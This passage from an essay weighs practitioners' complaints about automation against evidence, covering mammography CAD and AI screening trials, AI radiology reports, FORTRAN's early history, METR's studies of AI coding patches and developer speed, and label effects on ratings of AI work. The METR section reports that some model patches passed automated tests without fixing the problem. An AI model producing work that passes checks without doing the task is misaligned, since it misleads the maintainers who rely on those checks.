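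Lehman guessed that some radiologists relied too much on CAD and ignored suspicious spots it hadn't marked, which would fit experiments in which wrong AI advice misled readers. Radiologists may also have found the useful marks easy to dismiss because so many others were false. CAD put about three false marks on each normal examination, according to Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Karla Kerlikowske, a physician who studies screening, estimated from earlier research that using CAD on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers and cause 1,190 more false alarms. At three false marks per examination, radiologists would have to dismiss about 6,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

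### Why paid users liked a tool that didn't help

Radiologists' stake in CAD differed from shearmen's stake in the gig mill, because CAD didn't replace radiologists and their practices could charge for using it. Medicare paid $16.50 per mammogram for CAD in 2008, so a practice that read 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year could bill $165,000 for it. Yee quotes an editorial on Fenton's 2011 study by the biostatistician Donald Berry, who listed payment among the reasons for CAD's popularity. He also mentioned that CAD came built into digital equipment, that its marks comforted radiologists, and that relying on the marks might help them defend a malpractice suit.

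The payment gave CAD's users a financial reason to favor it, so their praise was weak evidence that it worked. They may well have believed what they said. A radiologist remembers the cancer she noticed because of an asterisk, but when she passes over a spot because it has no asterisk, she may never hear about the tumor that another doctor finds there a year later. Kolb's physicians could therefore all have been telling the truth about their cases even if CAD brought no benefit overall.

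By 2012, the facilities that Lehman's team followed used CAD for 83% of screening mammograms. Its estimated national cost was more than $400 million a year. In an editorial reported by Imaging Technology News (2015), Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD.

### MASAI and the current generation of AI

Current AI for mammograms uses neural networks trained on past images to give each new one a risk score. The largest completed randomized test of this approach is Sweden's MASAI trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the country's standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI marked suspicious findings and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported reading reduced the radiologists'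 reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers at screening.

The final results came in January 2026 from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
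| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to rule out that AI made interval cancers more than 20% more common, and it did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because that range includes a large reduction, no change and a modest increase, the trial didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count but overstates what the trial established. The AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, but Gommers and colleagues reported this difference only descriptively.

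The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its benefit to patients depends on which extra cancers the radiologists found. For every 10,000 women, screening found about 64 cancers with AI and about 50 without it. About 16 and 18 more, respectively, were diagnosed over the next two years. The AI group had 14 more cancers found at screening but only about 2 fewer afterwards. Some of the remaining 12 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, takes the more hopeful view, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing the two groups at their next screenings would help settle this, since the AI group should then have fewer cancers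 left to find.

The position paper also cites two nonrandomized studies in which AI increased the number of cancers found by 17% and 18%. ScreenTrustCAD used a different design. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, radiologists met to discuss the case even if neither of the first two had been worried. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study, reports that this design worked better than conventional reading.

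AI can also pick out women who need a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which offered an MRI scan to women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among the others. Because the MRI found the tumors, the trial is evidence that AI can choose whom to scan, but it doesn't show that AI can detect what radiologists can't.

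### Which doubts survive

MASAI refutes the general doubt that Berlin raised in 2007 by showing that software can help radiologists find more cancers with much less reading and no more false alarms. Fenton and Lehman were still right about CAD, which was a different product. If a radiologist rejected today's AI because of her experience with CAD's asterisks, her complaint would be outdated.

Whether the results will hold at new sites is less certain. CAD also did well in early studies, then disappointed in ordinary clinics. Among MASAI's first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without (*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review), while American radiologists in Lehman's study recalled about 9%. American practices also usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI there would assist a single reader instead of replacing some second readings. Germany's system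 is closer to Sweden's, since two radiologists independently read each mammogram (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). England began its own trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Results may also change with the software. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared two versions of one AI model. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which were diagnosed after radiologists had cleared the screening images, giving 44.5% of them the highest score, against 45.0% for the older version.

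No results yet show whether AI-supported screening saves lives, which would take longer to find out. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence about screening by AI alone.

### When experts give good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists trusted an AI too little, whereas CAD's critics had worried about too much trust. In the experiment, professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's estimate on the screen and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

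Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with what Bayes' rule would recommend. Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9, enough by itself to raise the chance to 50%. The radiologist sees little sign of pneumonia, and her own reading has a likelihood ratio of one third. If she and the AI make their mistakes independently, the right calculation is:

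1/9 × 9 × 1/3 = 1/3, or a 25% chance

If she treats the AI's ratio as 3 instead of 9, she gets odds of 1/9, and her estimate stays at 10%, where it was before either she or the AI read the X-ray. These numbers are invented, but the radiologists in the experiment did underweight the AI's information compared with their own.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both often react to the same shadow in an image. Because of the two mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it was usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The MASAI trial had good results with radiologists who used the AI's marks, which suggests that this advice doesn't always apply. But those radiologists worked on a different task, and the trial also used the AI to decide which mammograms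 needed two readers.

A panel of experts provided the reference diagnoses in the experiment, so it was a weaker test than following patients over time. It still shows why a radiologist's low opinion of an AI's advice can be sincere but mistaken. She knows in detail why she reached her own reading but sees only a number from the AI.

### AI-written reports

Radiologists also write reports that describe what they see and what it probably means. In blind comparisons, other radiologists judge a human and an AI report on the same image. Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison on 246 chest X-rays in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, and the raters preferred the AI's report in up to 40.5% of cases.

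Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision-language models in radiology report generation*, had a panel of radiologists compare reports by the AI Flamingo-CXR with the original human ones. At least half of the panel rated the AI's report as good as or better than the human one for 56.1% of X-rays from intensive care. For outpatients and less severely ill hospital patients, the figure was 77.7%, and it reached 94% when there was nothing important to find. These results would support a radiologist's complaint that the AI struggled with difficult cases, but mostly not a complaint about its routine reports.

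In the outpatient and general hospital group, the panel also found clinically significant errors in both reports in 24.8% of cases, in only the AI's report in 22.8%, and in only the human's in 14.0%. In total, 47.6% of the AI reports and 38.8% of the human reports had such errors. The AI did worse, but by much less than a list of only the AI's errors would have suggested. Both systems are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

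Panel members often disagreed about which report was better, and even when they all agree, they can all miss the same faint shadow. To learn which report was right about the shadow, researchers would have to check the patient's later scans or biopsy, just as Fenton and Lehman checked cancer registries.

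## Programming: what developers say, what tests say and what maintainers accept

A program is easier to check than a translation or a mammogram, because anyone can run it and see whether it works and how long it takes. In the 1950s, running programs was enough to settle whether a machine could produce ones as fast as those written by hand. Running them settles less today, because developers who object to AI-written code often concede that it runs but say it is clumsy, hard to change later or not worth the time it takes to review.

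### The compiler that programmers didn't believe in

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote in machine language or in assembly language, a more readable notation for the same instructions. They had to spell out every step, including where in memory to find each number. A compiler does this work by translating formulas and short commands into machine instructions. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) that programmers were convinced nobody could automate efficient programming.

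They had good reasons. Earlier systems for "automatic programming" made computers run five or ten times slower, and Backus had written one of those systems himself. Promoters had also credited their systems with almost human abilities, but programmers who tried the systems found them clumsy and full of exceptions. A programmer who said in 1954 that automatic code was slower than her own was right about the systems she had probably used.

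IBM's next computer, the 704, made the compiler's job harder. Older machines had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, which scientific calculations need. They spent most of their time simulating it, so wasted steps elsewhere hardly mattered. The 704 did this arithmetic about ten times faster, so users would notice any waste.

Suppose a program adds up one row of a table with 100 rows, which the computer stores column by column. The simple way to locate each number is to multiply its column number by 100 and add the row number. A good programmer would notice that each number in the row is stored 100 places after the one before, and would just add 100. The FORTRAN compiler looked for the same shortcut, and could use it if the programmer had written the repetition as a DO statement, which repeats some lines while a counter goes up by a fixed amount.

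In 1954, John Backus's team announced that FORTRAN programs would run in about the same time as hand-coded ones. Backus later admitted that they wrote this "more of faith than of knowledge". The team presented its plans to customers who had ordered an IBM 704, and most of them didn't believe the claim about speed. The team also promised that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. It said the compiler would be ready in about six months, but it took more than two years.

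The first evidence came from the FORTRAN team. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a fairly large program in four hours. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days and would not have made the program appreciably faster. The team warned that one case chosen by a system's own authors is seldom a good measure of the system. In *Automatic Programming* (1958), Backus reported that users had found FORTRAN programs about as fast as hand-coded ones. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, calculated that each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with hand coding.

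IBM had an obvious interest in these results, and neither paper gives timings for the same jobs coded both ways. Ryckman's *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* gives a more independent account, from a customer, General Motors' research laboratories. FORTRAN cut the laboratories' programming and coding effort to between a fifth and a tenth of what assembly language required. The overall cost of a typical program, counting both people and computer time, fell by a factor of two and a half. Within eight months, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the work on the laboratories' 704.

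By April 1958, more than half of 26 computer centers surveyed were using FORTRAN for most of their problems. Customers could have preferred it even if the skeptics had been right about the speed of its programs, because savings on programming could outweigh the cost of slower runs. Suppose that solving a problem by hand coding cost $100, with $75 spent on programming and debugging and $25 on running the program. If FORTRAN cut the $75 to $19, the total would fall to $44, or to $69 if the program took twice as long to run. Users' own reports about speed are therefore better evidence of it than FORTRAN's popularity.

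Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, were more cautious than the 1954 announcement. They wrote that the compiled program usually compared well with a hand-coded one, provided that the user wrote loops with DO statements and didn't ask for unnecessary steps. So the general doubt about speed was wrong by 1957, at least for scientific programs, though some people held on to it. In *Transcript of Presentation*, the computer scientist who introduced Backus at a 1978 conference admitted that in 1959 he was still "steadfastly resisting" languages like FORTRAN.

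Like the programmers, IBM had been right about one property of the compiler and wrong about another. Its promise about debugging turned out to be false. Early users who left out a parenthesis got a message about a "nonzero level reduction", which Ryckman said beginners could never understand.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Running time measures only one part of code quality. AI companies often test their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. The model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on it. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept and then have to work with the resulting code.

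METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches as they would in their own projects, either accepting each patch or requesting changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

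The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 as a simple correction for the maintainers' strictness.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 out of 100 problems. At the average gap, its adjusted score from maintainers would be 36, which means maintainers would actually accept about 24 or 25 of its patches. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would have failed review, even after the adjustment.

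The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches were poor in quality; for instance, they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't properly fix the original problem. The last two are faults in how the program works, so the tests had missed more than matters of taste.

The kinds of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. A maintainer who complained about "AI code" in general would have overlooked these differences.

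Many of the maintainers' objections to the human patches were probably small, since they rated 85% of those patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. But even when METR counted every patch that reached this lower bar as a success, the models scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so minor objections don't seem to explain the whole gap.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found an acceptable patch for only one problem. The tests therefore rarely rejected good work, though they often passed work that a maintainer would not accept.

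The comparison favored people in some ways. Each model had one attempt at a patch and could not respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The human patches had already passed such a review. Maintainers might also have recognized the human patches from their own projects or spotted the AI patches by their style. METR was lenient towards the AI in other ways. It asked maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include new tests, and it told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

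The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer. The problems were old, and the reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR thought better prompting might fix many of the faults, and it drew no conclusion about what AI could do in principle.

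Despite these limits, the study supports what many developers had said about AI patches at the time. The reviewers didn't know who had written the patches, and they had no job to lose if the AI did well. They may have had a reason to be strict, because maintainers have to repair any bad code they accept, but that reason applies to human patches too.

### Developers who thought they were faster

A maintainer can inspect the patch she is judging, but a developer who says that AI saves her time has to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it.

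In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with the time they actually took. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

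These practitioners judged the AI too favorably, which shows that workers don't always exaggerate an AI's faults and that their praise can be mistaken too. Like the radiologists who remembered the cancers that CAD had caught, a developer may remember the page of code that appeared in seconds and forget the half hour she spent correcting it. She may also find the work less tiring and mistake that for working faster.

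*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other experiments in which AI saved time. In a study by GitHub, which sells the AI assistant Copilot, freelancers using the tool finished a programming task 55.8% faster. At ANZ Bank, programmers using Copilot were 42.3% faster on short exercises. Google's developers were about 21% faster on a realistic task, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for skill and familiarity with the task. METR's developers knew their projects unusually well, so they probably had less to gain from an assistant than a freelancer starting a new program did.

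METR's result also went out of date quickly. In August 2025 it began a follow-up with newer tools and more developers. In the results it reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the follow-up understated how much time AI saved.

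Studies can avoid this problem by giving everyone an AI and varying which one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task and had no group without AI, but it shows that a developer's experience with last year's assistant may be a poor guide to this year's.

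Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how long they had worked, but people who are poor at estimating time can still be good at seeing that a patch is wrong. The trial therefore doesn't justify dismissing what developers say about AI in general, though it is sometimes used that way. To find out how well developers judge patches, researchers have to show them patches, as the merge study did.

### Code that someone else has to change

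Some developers accept that AI code works now but predict that latent defects will make it a burden later. A program can do its job while being so tangled that the next person needs a week to make a one-day change. Engineers call the ease of changing a program its maintainability. The most direct way to test it is to have someone else change the program.

Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI help and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each result to a new developer, who had to extend it without AI. If AI help had made the code harder to understand, the new developers should have taken longer to extend it.

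The two groups didn't differ significantly in how long the second change took or in the quality of the code they produced. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, so its users apparently worked faster without making the code detectably harder for the next person to change.

The researchers also scored the code with CodeHealth, which rates code from 1 to 10 and deducts points for patterns that make it hard to follow. Borg's employer, CodeScene, makes CodeHealth and so has an interest in its use. But the researchers reached the same conclusion from completion time, which doesn't depend on CodeHealth.

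The experiment leaves two parts of the complaint open. It took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used AI to complete lines or answer questions. Coding agents, which plan and carry out whole tasks, came later. It also tested only one change made soon after the first, whereas developers worry about changes piling up over years. Borg and colleagues say future studies should examine two risks: AI may produce far more code than a program needs, and developers who hand over their thinking to AI may stop understanding their own programs.

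Records of real projects give some support to the worry about accumulation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Code complexity and warnings from automated code checkers rose and stayed higher. The adopters had chosen to use Cursor, so they may have differed from the other projects in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Warnings and complexity are also only signs of trouble, so a stronger test would follow the same projects for several years and count bugs and the hours developers spent on later changes.

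Together, these results don't support the claim that all code written with AI help is hard to maintain. The claim that heavy use of AI gradually makes a project harder to maintain is more plausible, but less well tested.

### Poor patches and too many patches

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, often complain that AI contributions are overwhelming them. They may mean that the patches are bad or that there are too many to read, and the two claims need different evidence.

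A maintainer who has ten hours a week for reviews and spends half an hour on each patch can review 20. If ten patches arrive each week and six are good, she accepts six and has time left over. If AI makes patches so easy to write that 60 arrive, and the same share are good (36), she can still review only 20, so she accepts about 12 and leaves 40 unread. The average patch is no worse than before, and a blinded comparison would show no drop in quality. She would still be right to complain that she gets more patches than she can review, even if every patch were good.

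The effort of writing a patch used to limit how many people sent one, and it showed that the sender cared enough to spend an evening on it. When a patch takes a minute to produce, the maintainer does most of the work of finding out whether it is any good.

The case of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows why it matters who sends the work. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 because his team had spent too much time on worthless reports, many of them written by AI. But a few months earlier, he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find flaws in curl, which led to about 50 fixes. His praise is more convincing because he already had strong reason to dislike AI reports. He objected mainly to people who passed on an AI's claims without checking them.

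Projects have responded with different rules, and their reasons matter as much as the rules. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, adopted a ban in 2025 because it was unclear whether contributors could legally vouch for AI-written code. QEMU's ban would apply even to flawless code, so it isn't evidence that AI patches are bad.

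Other projects allow AI but hold a person responsible for the result. Fedora, another version of Linux, adopted such a policy in 2025. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read and understand AI-written code before they ask anyone else to review it. This rule addresses volume as well as quality, because contributors, like reviewers, must spend time on each patch. A project whose only problem is too many patches could also limit how many each newcomer may have open at once, whatever tools they use.

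To find out whether AI contributions are worse, a project could compare the share of AI patches that pass a blinded review with the share of human patches that do. It could also track the number of patches waiting and the hours spent reviewing to see whether there are too many.

### Where coding models stand now

METR measures progress in coding with time horizons. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Estimates have risen so fast that METR has struggled to find hard enough tasks. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months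 earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, warned that the range of uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

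Time horizons are easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

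A model's time horizon also depends on how its success is judged. In the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the automated tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but the gap is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point about work inside AI companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. He had to convert scores from another benchmark, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratios.

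Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Newsroom America summarizes two examples from METR's November results. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The staff design such tests for a living, so they have expertise but also a stake in the result. A fair check would include tests designed by people and hide from the judges who designed each one.

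Several complaints that were once reasonable are out of date for newer models. It is no longer true that AI is good only for short snippets, or that it fails at every task that would take a person more than an hour. AI did slow down the experienced developers METR studied in early 2025, but METR's later data suggest that it now speeds developers up. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass tests applies to models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who makes that complaint about the models of late 2026 needs new reviews to support it, and so does a company that cites test scores as proof that its patches are ready to merge.

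Better models won't resolve the complaint about volume. If AI agents send a project ten times as many patches, its maintainers will need more reviewers or stricter limits, even if every patch is as good as what the maintainers write themselves.

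## When experts mark automated work down too far

The maintainers who reviewed METR's patches didn't know which ones an AI had written, but practitioners usually know when they are judging a machine's output, and that knowledge can lower their ratings. A label effect is the change in a rating that comes only from learning that a machine made the work. It can lead a practitioner to complain about adequate work, which raises her false-complaint rate.

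### Identical work with different labels

To isolate a label effect, researchers show the same work to two randomly chosen groups. They tell one group that a person made it and the other that a machine did. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be the cause.

Suppose the drug company recruits 400 Somali translators and asks each to score one leaflet out of 100. Half get the human translation and half get the machine's. A coin toss decides what each translator hears about its origin, so about half the labels are false. The average scores might look like this:

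| | Labeled "human" | Labeled "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80 | 72 |
| Machine translation | 70 | 62 |

The "machine" label lowers either leaflet's score by 8 points. Under the same label, the machine's leaflet scores 10 points lower than the human one, which is the real difference in quality as these translators see it. If the company had used only honest labels, it would have compared 80 with 62 and found a gap of 18. The translators would have been right that the machine's version was worse but would have overstated the gap by 8 points. If the company required a score of 65, it would also have rejected the machine's leaflet, which deserved to pass.

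Many experiments cover only one row of this table. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that most use only human-made items, so they can measure the effect of the label but can't compare it with the effect of the true source.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of writing. They used a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. GPT-4 retold the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's fit each style better. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's version was credited to Queneau. GPT-4's share was therefore 13.7 percentage points higher with swapped labels than with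 true ones.

The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's prestige may explain part of the effect. Haverals and Martin also had language models judge the texts, and they tested neutral labels only on the models. The models' choices shifted by 34.3 percentage points with the original labels and by a similar amount with neutral ones. This suggests that a label effect can occur without fear of job loss, although the models may have learned it from human writing.

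Effects on the general public can be much smaller. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed three slogans about drinking water to representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants rated the slogans about 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale (0.11 standard deviations) when they believed AI software, rather than a marketing professional, had written them. The difference was not statistically significant among the Americans alone. Trust in the supposed author's ability fell by about four times as much.

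In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable label effect when 254 participants read a very short story. Each group had so few people that the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one for slogans.

In the experiment described in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, which a colleague had supposedly written with or without AI help. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the AI label lowered their average rating of the colleague's competence from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, but did not significantly change their average rating of the code itself (7.02 versus 6.90).

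### Five causes of a low score

A practitioner may give labeled machine work a low score for at least five reasons, and some of them are sensible.

An expert who marks automated work down may reasonably expect hidden flaws. Given the Seattle hospital's results, a Somali translator who has checked three good lines has reason to doubt the fourth, though the same discount would be a mistake for Spanish. News readers who can't check the facts are in a similar position. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults judged an article less accurate when it carried an AI label. To test whether raters are discounting for hidden flaws, researchers could tell some of them that an independent expert had already checked every line. This should shrink any discount for hidden flaws but leave a discount unrelated to flaws in place.

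Suspicion of AI code can't fully explain how the engineers rated their colleagues, though, because a tool's hidden flaws don't depend on who uses it. According to Çıtak, the engineers took 0.83 points off a woman's competence rating when she had supposedly used AI, but only 0.41 off a man's.

A practitioner may also mark automated work down because she fears for her job. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing half of a group of translators a year's work whatever scores they give, while the other half's contracts depend on whether the client adopts machine translation. Both halves would score the same leaflet, labeled as machine-translated. If the translators with guaranteed work gave higher scores, fear of losing work would be a likely cause of the difference.

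Professional identity can matter even to someone whose income is safe. A retired translator, for example, may dislike the idea that software can do what took her twenty years to learn. To separate pride from money, researchers could have an independent expert vouch for two texts, one in her specialty and one in another field, and then compare how much an AI label lowers her score for each. Nikolova and colleagues describe four experiments by Millet and colleagues on music, paintings and posters, each with 206 to 800 participants. The bias against AI-labeled art was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. That suggests identity plays a part, although a belief about humans in general differs from pride in a profession.

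Some people prefer human work, as they might prefer a handmade table to an identical one from a factory. That taste is legitimate, but it isn't a complaint about quality. Researchers can look for this preference by asking raters separately how good the work is and how much they want it. The preference alone should lower only the second answer for AI work. In an experiment by Abel and Johnson, also described by Nikolova and colleagues, 654 Americans read the same story, labeled as written by either a human or AI. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story's creativity and literary merit, but not what they would pay to read the ending. The lower ratings therefore don't seem to come from a strong preference for buying human work.

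Finally, a rater may dislike a style that machines often use, such as one full of stock phrases, without thinking about machines at all. To test for this, an editor could add those phrases to human texts and remove them from machine texts, then show raters all the versions without labels. If texts with the phrases score lower whether a person or a machine wrote them, the raters dislike the style. Otherwise, they are reacting to something else in the text.

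### Does fear for one's job lower ratings?

Few experiments, if any, have directly tested whether people rate AI work lower when it threatens their jobs. None of the label experiments above varied what the raters stood to lose.

Surveys show that the fear is common. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 57% of artists said AI had reduced the individual artist's bargaining power, and 6% said AI had increased it. But the artists were describing their careers, so their answers don't show whether they would judge an AI picture unfairly.

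Researchers could test whether the threat of automation changes how experts rate automated work. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes a study in which professional graphic designers were randomly assigned to read about either the threat of automation to their field or a different source of competition. Those who read about automation became more interested in creative training than the others. The researchers would only have needed to ask both groups to rate a set of AI designs as well.

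The closest evidence on self-interest comes from soccer-ball firms in Sialkot, Pakistan. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a metal die that cuts more pentagons from each sheet of artificial leather, reducing the material cost per pentagon by almost 7%. They gave it to 35 firms, but after 15 months only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2015).

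Most of the firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first, so they would earn less while the owners got the savings. When the researchers asked firms why they hadn't adopted the die, the most common answer was resistance from cutters, some of whom had misinformed owners about its value.

At some of the firms, the researchers then offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's wages if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Among firms that hadn't yet adopted the die, five of the 13 with the offer adopted it within six months, compared with none of the 13 without the offer. The bonus probably made workers less hostile to the die, though owners may also have learned something from the demonstrations.

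This is good evidence that practitioners with a stake can make false complaints and that a modest payment can change the result. It is weaker evidence about ratings of AI output, because the researchers measured adoption rather than judgments of quality. The die also slowed the cutters down rather than replacing them.

### Writers who changed their verdict

If experts disliked AI work only out of self-interest, improving the work should not change their verdict. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested something close to this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programs in creative writing, to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three language models from 2024 did the same task. The writers and models received 20 sample passages, a description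 of the author's style and an outline of what to write, and each text was at most 450 words.

For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabeled human and AI passages. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage; the percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios.

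| Judges | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
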